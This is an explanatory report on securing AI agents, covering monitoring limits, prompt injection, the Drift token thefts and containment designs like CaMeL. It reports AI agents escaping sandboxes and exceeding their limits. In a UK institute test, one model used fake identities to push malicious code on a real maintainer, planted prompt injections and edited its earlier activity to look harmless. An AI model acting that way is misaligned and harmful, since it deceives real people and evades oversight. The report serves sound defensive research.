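The form is the hardest of these for a security monitor to catch. Anyone can submit a form on a public website, so a program that looks for break-ins or sandbox escapes might not flag it. The monitor would need information about what the form was for and whether anybody had asked Claude to send it. The link-shortening services were stepping stones on a very small scale, because they helped the model get past a limit on its own tool. Few developers would think to include them in a security review.

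Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This works even for actions that a monitor would not recognise as harmful. But the restriction doesn't cover internal use, where some of the behaviour appeared. It also makes the tests less realistic, and a developer that never tests a model on live websites may learn about such behaviour only from its customers.

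### Comparing the two developers

| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The research model ran without product safeguards; reasoning monitors now cover frontier models in training and tests | Unreleased models ran hacking tests without product safeguards; live monitors now cover these tests |
| Environments | Reasoning monitors centred on internal coding; the goal is every workload with tools | Monitoring covered internal coding agents and some tests; it now covers most internal agent work |
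| Actions | Alarms for network and account activity in research; now also reasoning and tool use | Mostly samples of transcripts, read afterwards; now live blocking of escapes in high-risk work |
| Whose systems | High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through one controlled service | New practices apply to partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards |

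Both companies had begun with coding agents, which was reasonable because these agents work on the company's own code and could damage it. Tests seemed safer because the developer had tried to isolate them. The test environments therefore had the fewest other safeguards and depended heavily on isolation, and people were not watching closely enough to notice quickly when it failed.

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a supporting service to get out of isolation, whereas Claude used an internet connection that somebody had left open. Checking the connection before the test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but probably not OpenAI's.

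The comparison relies mainly on what each company chose to publish, with little independent evidence to check it against. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used and monitored AI agents internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR had unusual access, including to the companies' most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. However, it let companies redact information or withdraw without public notice, and it tried not to invite comparisons between them. The report is therefore little help in deciding which company had the widest coverage.

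### The cost of monitoring everything

Serious incidents are very rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitor is accurate. This complicates the obvious remedy for incidents like these, which is to monitor everything. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through an example for programs that look for break-ins on a computer network.

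The network in the example records a million events a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves ten records, so 20 records in every million belong to an intrusion. Let p be that share, 0.00002. Let d be the chance that the monitor flags a record that belongs to an intrusion, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

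The table shows the results for a monitor that never misses an intrusion, so that d = 1.

| Harmless records flagged (f) | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 67% |

If a monitor is right about 99 per cent of harmless records, 499 out of every 500 of its alarms would still be false. The detection rate matters much less. If the monitor in the last row caught only 70 per cent of the intrusion records, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 67 to 58 per cent. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's usefulness.

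These figures are assumptions, but Anthropic's review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms and at most six correct ones. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 instead, it would have raised one or two false alarms.

Suppose Anthropic used that second, excellent monitor on all 481 million transcripts. It would raise about 4,800 false alarms to find seven harmful runs, the six from July and the one from January. The monitor would be as accurate as before, but the wider scope would add hundreds of millions of transcripts with almost no harmful runs among them. The comparison is rough because a transcript is not always a whole run and less serious behaviour also deserves attention.

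*Intrusion Detection*, a lecture from the University of Texas, warns that frequent false alarms can lead staff to disable or ignore a detection system. Something similar happened when Anthropic reviewed its training environments for flaws that let models cheat. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Under OpenAI's new rule, false alarms can also interrupt experiments, because any serious alert that staff can't resolve within half an hour should stop the experiment involved.

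A developer can reduce the work by checking in stages. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first scan discarded 98 per cent, and Claude read the rest before any human review. But each stage passes on only what it detects, so an incident that the first scan discards never reaches Claude or a human reviewer.

Better detectors also help. Hopper, a system that Ho and colleagues described in 2021, looks for lateral movement in a company's login records. It links logins into paths and looks for those in which somebody switches to a different credential and reaches a machine that their own account could not access. The researchers tested it on more than 780 million logins recorded at one company over 15 months. It detected 94.5 per cent of just over 300 attacks and raised fewer than nine alerts a day on average, few enough for a small team to investigate.

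Nearly all of those attacks were simulations, so Hopper's detection rate against real intruders is less certain. AI agents may also be harder to catch this way. OpenAI's agents at first ran their message board with a credential OpenAI had given them, so a detector that looks for a change of credential would have found nothing.

Containment avoids much of the false alarm problem because nobody has to judge each event. A properly sealed environment blocks outgoing connections in every run, harmless or not. Staff still need to check the environments, but there are far fewer of them than events. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify before every cybersecurity evaluation that the sandbox can contact only the model. A simple check for direct internet access would have missed OpenAI's package service, which the sandboxes were connected to for good reason. Anthropic therefore also wants partners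 to have the model try to escape before the real test, under close human supervision and with the internet disconnected.

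## How AI agents connect systems that were separate

A developer can seal off a test environment, but a deployed agent needs connections to other systems to do its job. The accountant's agent, which chases clients for missing paperwork, has to read the mailbox, check the records server and send reminders. This gives one program access to both the mailbox and the records server. Before the accountant installed it, only the staff connected the two, by reading a message and deciding what to do about it.

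Suppose an agent has n tools, and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of systems and data that each tool can reach. The agent's reach R is then at least all of these sets combined:

R ⊇ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

The formula does not include the agent's task, so an agent that only sends reminders has the same reach as one that runs the whole office if both have the same tools. An agent's reach can be larger than the combined sets, because the agent may find something through one tool that gives it access to a system none of its tools connects to. For example, a client might have emailed the accountant a password for a tax website.

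As an agent gains tools, the number of routes between systems grows faster than the number of tools. An agent that can read from five systems and write to three can carry information along up to 15 routes. Letting it read from a sixth system adds up to three more, though the person who approves the change sees only one new permission.

Adding tools has also become easy. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to find and use tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a count of tens of thousands of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools.

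### A program with two masters

An attacker can sometimes use a program's permissions without breaking into it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code people write into code a computer can run. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records.

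Users could ask the compiler to save debugging notes in a file of their choice, and one user gave the name of the billing file. He wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it write the notes over the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm.

It is hard to say which part was at fault. The code that saved the notes was originally correct, and became dangerous only when the staff gave the compiler its new permission. To foresee the problem, the staff would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

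Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the company, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, credentials that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Users would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and they could supply one for the billing file only if they already had access to it.

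### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. Suppose a stranger sends the accountant a message with a hidden instruction to forward a client's tax return. The stranger cannot open the records server, but the agent can, and it can also send email. If the agent follows the instruction, it uses the accountant's authority on the stranger's behalf, as the compiler used Tymshare's.

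Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes this comparison and predicts that networks of AI agents will produce confused deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security software, but the comparison is sound. In one respect agents are more vulnerable than the compiler, which could distinguish the file name from the rest of its input. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and has to infer which to follow.

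In an access graph, arrows lead out of the agent to whatever its permissions let it reach. Prompt injection adds arrows into the agent, because anyone who can write something it will read may be able to influence what it does. If the agent reads email, that includes almost anyone. Any one attempt may well fail, but an attacker can easily make many. If each had a 1 per cent chance of working and they were independent, an attacker who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

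The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* calls this combination by an existing name, the "lethal trifecta", and describes it as "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". A reviewer who checked the accountant's three tools one at a time might reasonably find nothing wrong with any of them.

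A shared agent can become a confused deputy even without hidden instructions. Wing Security, another security company, warns that such agents may let users do indirectly what they are not allowed to do directly. A trainee who cannot open the payroll folder could ask the office agent what everyone earns. This is closer to Hardy's story, since the trainee is a legitimate user making an ordinary request.

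### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Someone can also use an agent's access without interacting with the agent. Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To keep track of these conversations, companies typically connect Drift to other systems, especially their customer records at the cloud company Salesforce. For these connections, Drift held tokens, which are credentials that let one program use an account in another without a password.

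The intruders began with Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft. According to The Record, Mandiant found that they had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, from March to June 2025. They copied material from several code repositories and studied both companies' systems. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

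Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from about 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They looked up customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues think these credentials were the main aim, which would make the sales records a stepping stone.

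The intruders used the stolen tokens to exploit the access of Drift's AI chatbot without using the chatbot itself, so monitoring its answers or reasoning would not have helped. There is no sign that anyone tricked the chatbot, and tokens from an ordinary program with the same connections would have worked just as well.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number of thefts is uncertain because the larger figure counts possible victims and some affected companies may not have said so.

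Most of these companies would probably have considered a website chat tool much less important than their customer records. But Drift's cloud environment held the tokens of many customers, so a single break-in there gave access to all of them. Having the tokens in one place also made the thefts easier to stop. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token for Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the intruders had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The investigators advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

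### The UK institute's test

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the AI itself caused the trouble, using access the testers had given it. The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The agents worked in sandboxes that separated them from the institute's other systems.

The institute deliberately gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, gives these results:

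| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 therefore went beyond its task in about 21 per cent of its runs. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort.

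That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. It also planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. When someone publicly challenged its proposed change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

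The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice them until 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute admits that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented the worst outcomes.

In the UK test, no agent escaped from its sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls what happened an authority failure, because the agent could do more than the testers meant to authorise. He contrasts it with the containment failure at OpenAI, where agents got more access by defeating security controls. The distinction is useful because a stronger sandbox would have made no difference in the UK test. However, the testers had never told the agent what it was not authorised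 to do. They thought a model with alignment training would not need telling to avoid using the internet against real people.

Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The error may explain part of its behaviour, but the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test for the institute whether a clear instruction would have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting the malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

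With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when asked directly. But it continued the attack when it resumed the task, and did so in every sample even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers rightly worry about those three cases, but the instruction prevented the attack in the other 22. Telling the model what it must not do worked far better than giving it facts from which it could have inferred this. The instruction might work better still in the prompt itself, where developers would normally put it. The problem extends beyond Mythos 5, since six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because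 it was more aware that it might be in a test.

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic had paused and then resumed outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It blamed the UK incident and its own evaluation incidents on poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence in a way that lets them carry on), and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

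Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge can be solved, and to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. It wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic described the model's behaviour as severe.

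UK AISI has started requiring testers to justify internet access, which used to be the default for cyber ranges. It also concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (UK AISI, 2026).

### How much unneeded access agents have

The UK agents had access to the whole internet, although they mainly needed to download tools. It is harder to estimate how much unneeded access agents have in ordinary use, because the closest measurements do not cover AI agents themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis, in which the users and programs in its cloud data used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 per cent of which had more access than they needed. Companies often connect agents to systems like these.

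*SkillScope* (2026) comes closer. It examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people publish for agents to use, and looked for those that collected information or carried out operations the user's task did not require. The "tools" category had the most of these over-privileged skills, with 2,211, or 33.55 per cent of them, which implies a total of about 6,600. The percentage does not show what share of all tools are over-privileged. The study also measured what people had published, not what companies had installed.

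Some excess permissions build up over time. *MCP-38* describes tools that request more permissions as they gain features but keep them all when developers remove those features. Having AI models set the permissions does not reliably solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models both withheld access a task needed and granted access it did not need.

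Counting unused permissions is also an imperfect way to measure risk. If the accountant's agent files tax returns only in January, its June records would make a necessary permission look excessive. A more serious error is to overlook a dangerous combination of permissions because they are all in use. An agent that reads strangers' emails, opens client records and sends messages every day has the lethal trifecta, but it would show no excess because it uses all its permissions.

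### Old problems or new ones

Some security writers think that agents mainly expose problems that organisations already had. Cosgrove (2026) takes this view in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. OODA Loop's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems. They're Revealing Them* lists some of these problems: organisations copy one employee's permissions to the next, let people keep their access when they change jobs, and never review files that someone shared "temporarily". Staff may not know that they can open an old salary spreadsheet, but an agent searching on their behalf can find it in seconds.

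The way organisations grant access supports this argument. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations give people permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent that receives an employee's permissions can therefore access everything the role might require, even if the agent only sends reminders. The Drift thefts also fit this argument, since stolen tokens were a familiar problem before chatbots used tokens.

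A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues the opposite, that organisations designed their rules for human users and conventional software, and that agents differ from both. The UK test is good evidence for this. The institute had given the agent internet access on purpose, so there was no forgotten permission to clean up, and an ordinary program with the same connection would not have invented people to deceive a maintainer. Prompt injection is also partly new. A user could make Hardy's compiler misuse its authority only through the file name they gave it, whereas an agent may take instructions from almost anything it reads.

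*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found in a user study that excessive permissions persist in AI agents "alongside new issues unique to them". Participants became less willing to grant permissions when an agent made mistakes. This suggests that a competent agent could accumulate a lot of access, and an attacker could still steal its tokens.

Giving one agent several permissions can create a new problem, even though most of those permissions, taken individually, seem to carry only old ones. The accountant's office had used its mailbox, records server and outgoing mail for years, but a stranger's email could not make them work together until an agent had access to all three.

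## Where to draw the boundary around an agent

The accountant could act at any of five points to stop a stranger's email from making the agent leak his clients' records. He could confine the agent to its own machine, restrict what that machine can contact, restrict what the agent's account can open, limit the agent to its current task, or track where each piece of information came from. All five apply two principles that are older than AI agents.

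### Least privilege and zero trust

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote the standard definition of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They valued it mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. They also wanted systems to check every access to every object, and were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) applies similar ideas to whole networks. Many older networks trusted any machine inside the firewall. Under zero trust, a policy engine evaluates each request based on the requester, the device and the circumstances, and a separate enforcement point allows or blocks the connection. Permission lasts for one session and covers one resource, so an employee who has just opened the mailbox must pass another check to open the records server.

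Both principles work best when someone can say in advance what a job requires. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so its operator often can't specify this beforehand. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

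OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because no rule covered the case. The agent might pay, because it needs the service to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, so the payment would pass a check even though nobody had authorised the agent to renew a contract.

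Prompt injection causes the same difficulty. The request comes from the right agent, on the right machine, for a file the agent is allowed to open. Each of the five boundaries catches some of these requests and misses others.

| Boundary | What the operator checks | What does the checking | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Whether the agent's code can affect anything outside | A sandbox or virtual machine | Harmful use of a permitted exit, such as email |
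| Network | Which destinations the machine can contact | Firewalls and gateways | Misuse of a permitted destination, including one that leads elsewhere |
| Identity | Which agent is asking, and for whom | Login services and the system that holds the resource | A manipulated agent with a valid credential |
| Task | Whether the action belongs to the current job | An authorisation service or a person | Harm that looks like part of the job |
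| Data flow | Where each value came from and who may receive it | Software that runs the agent's plan | False content in a permitted step |

### The machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. It can confine an agent whether the agent uses an approved tool or writes its own script, but it cannot distinguish good uses of a permitted channel from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent leak private data in a plausible message.

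Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, describe a monitor outside the virtual machine that tries to close this gap. It checks every file change and network request that leaves the machine against a policy, which lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. If the policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the monitor can hold the action while the agent keeps working.

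Suppose an agent is setting up a programming project using an online guide with a step for installing a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so a monitor that always refused them would break ordinary work. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the project. When the script runs there and tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request. A second AI model, which decides doubtful cases, then has good evidence for discarding the script.

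The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent, and the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent without protection. A stricter version refused everything that the policy did not clearly allow. It completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks and was not measurably more secure. Much of the system's usefulness therefore depends on the second model's judgment, which an attacker can also try to manipulate.

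Kairos assumes that the agent can't break out of the virtual machine. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines underneath. They were one step short of breaking out of the virtual machines too, which is too close for anyone to rely on a single layer.

### The network

OpenAI's sandboxes already had a network boundary before July, but it left open the route through the package service.

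In August, OpenAI announced that high-risk or untrusted workloads may have neither direct nor transitive internet access. The exception is a service that provides cached internet access for workflows that need it. The company is also changing the systems around these workloads:

- Two independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, limit which internal and external systems a workload can contact.
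- Technical controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new routes out.
- Staff are isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still contact, so that none of them offers a less protected way round.
- Separate monitors watch for attempts to get past the limits, and traps inside the network raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

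This ban addresses the stepping-stone problem more directly than a list of critical assets could, because it covers everything a workload can reach. It would have prohibited the path through the package service even before anyone knew of a flaw there. It also protects third parties such as Hugging Face. OpenAI now also designs for the possibility that an agent takes over an entire cluster, in which case there should still be "minimal, if any, paths outward".

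Whether the ban works depends partly on which workloads count as high-risk or untrusted. The first attempt to get out through the package service came from an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet, a job that few people would have rated as high-risk. OpenAI is narrowing outside access for all its research clusters, but a workload not labeled high-risk may still get live web access after a case-by-case review.

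The permitted web service also needs careful design. The agents that created a Hugging Face repository in May reached the site through an earlier service of this kind. One of them also set up a small program there to relay web traffic. They had turned a permitted connection into a new stepping stone outside OpenAI. A service that returned only stored copies of pages would make this much harder than one that fetched live pages on request.

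Nobody can enforce a ban on indirect routes without finding those routes. OpenAI plans to use its own models to test the boundaries regularly, but a test that finds no route out doesn't prove that none exists.

The ban would not help the accountant, because his agent has to contact clients. He needs a boundary that allows some outside communication.

### Identity

An identity boundary depends on knowing which agent is making a request and for whom. Users often share their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises this practice because nobody can then tell the user's actions from the agent's. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, linked to the person or system operating it.

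NIST also warns against long-lived keys and tokens that work for anyone who holds them. The Drift thefts depended on stolen tokens. Newer protocols can tie a token to its rightful holder, so a thief needs more than a copy of the token to use it. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them.

Checking only the agent's permissions, and not the requester's, leaves a large gap. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent permission to install updates and change files on all its devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this. Checking the employee's authority would stop the deletion, but it would not stop an injected instruction that arrives while the agent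 is working for someone with that authority.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments on Booth and colleagues' paper until 2 April, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI), the centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and is still inviting feedback. It plans to demonstrate existing identity standards with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. The first phase will exclude agents from untrusted sources outside an organisation.

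The six agencies give companies firmer advice in their guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They recommend least privilege and low-risk uses, and tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the process may carry less risk.

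### The task

A task boundary limits the purposes for which an agent may use a tool. OpenAI's guide describes a token that records a job's purpose and limits. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a particular resource and action. Sensitive steps need a new grant or stronger approval.

For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may follow them and propose the change, but its task doesn't include deploying code, so the harm goes no further than the proposed change.

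OpenAI suggests judging a deployment partly by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else must make an independent decision. This is practical when actions are unpredictable, because the operator doesn't have to foresee every step. The operator still needs a realistic view of what each permitted action can do. For example, the accountant might think reminders are harmless and overlook that one could ask a client to pay into a fraudster's account while looking much like any other.

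Tight limits can also prevent legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted actions on two models, using 20 AgentDojo banking cases per condition. The gateway reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100 to 80 per cent with both models because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models resisted every attack without any defence, so the gateway had no measurable benefit in this small test.

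### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which abilities an agent may combine within a session:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these properties. If a job needs all three in one session, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule draws on the lethal trifecta but covers more, because an agent that can delete files has property C even if it can't send anything out.

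The accountant's agent has all three. He could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by cutting off its access to the records and the private mailbox. He could also restrict C, so that the agent writes only to trusted recipients or waits for him to approve each draft. Any of these changes would keep a stranger's message from leading to a leak.

Meta also allows some changes during a session. An agent could browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Starting a new session with an empty context also resets the count, since the new session doesn't contain the text that might have manipulated the old one.

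A designer can apply the rule using a list of the agent's tools and data, without predicting what the agent will do. That is a considerable advantage over trying to write a complete set of permissions.

However, Meta presents it as protection against the worst effects of prompt injection, and says it is not enough to deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 had open internet access but no access to the institute's other systems. That looks like a permitted combination of A and C, yet the model used it to attack a stranger's software project. Removing private data protects the operator's secrets but does little to protect other people the agent can reach online.

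Sessions can also affect each other. OpenAI's agents left notes on the package service for agents in other runs to find. A designer who thought of the service only as a source of software might not have counted those notes as untrustworthy input.

### Following a request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives the emails or web pages involved. A quarantined model reads that material but has no tools.

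An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against policies the operator has chosen.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) illustrates the process with a simple program. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a 3 p.m. meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

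1. The planning model writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send him the message.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model finds an address in them. The interpreter stores it with a label that shows its origin.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks whether the policy allows a recipient from that source.

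Suppose a stranger posts an instruction in the channel to send out the company's files. The quarantined model may read it but has no tools to carry it out. The program contains no step for sending the files, and the instruction can't add one because the planning model never sees it.

If the stranger instead posts a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it. The program's steps are still correct, but one of them now contains the attacker's data. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop this attack. It would also stop the message if the address in the channel were really Bob's, because the label records only where the address came from.

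That side effect helps explain CaMeL's benchmark results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later reruns confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without the policy checks, keeping the two models separate in both cases.

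| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

On these tasks, the separation alone stopped almost every attack. The policy checks stopped the few that remained, but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. The figures are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, each attempted three times.

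*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Researchers presenting rival systems did both reruns, and they had less reason than CaMeL's designers to make it perform well. Different models and policies could also explain some of the gap.

### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' information to be sent to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the information to an outside address as well.

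The first two agents handled the hidden instruction as data, as they should under CaMeL. But the coordinator included the database material in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The hidden instruction therefore reached the messaging agent's planning model, which added a step that emailed the information out. The coordinator served as a stepping stone even though no one had taken control of it.

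The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it passes between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL.

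Those averages hide large differences between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because in a large test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. Even with multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still influence which of the program's existing branches the agent follows.

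Protection seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one for the strongest two. These tests had no extra data policies, so they leave out the checks that reduced completion so much in the banking tasks.

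Other successors to CaMeL are designed to recover some of the lost work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and reports what to fix to the planning model, but it can reject some safe plans because it analyzes a simplified version of the program.

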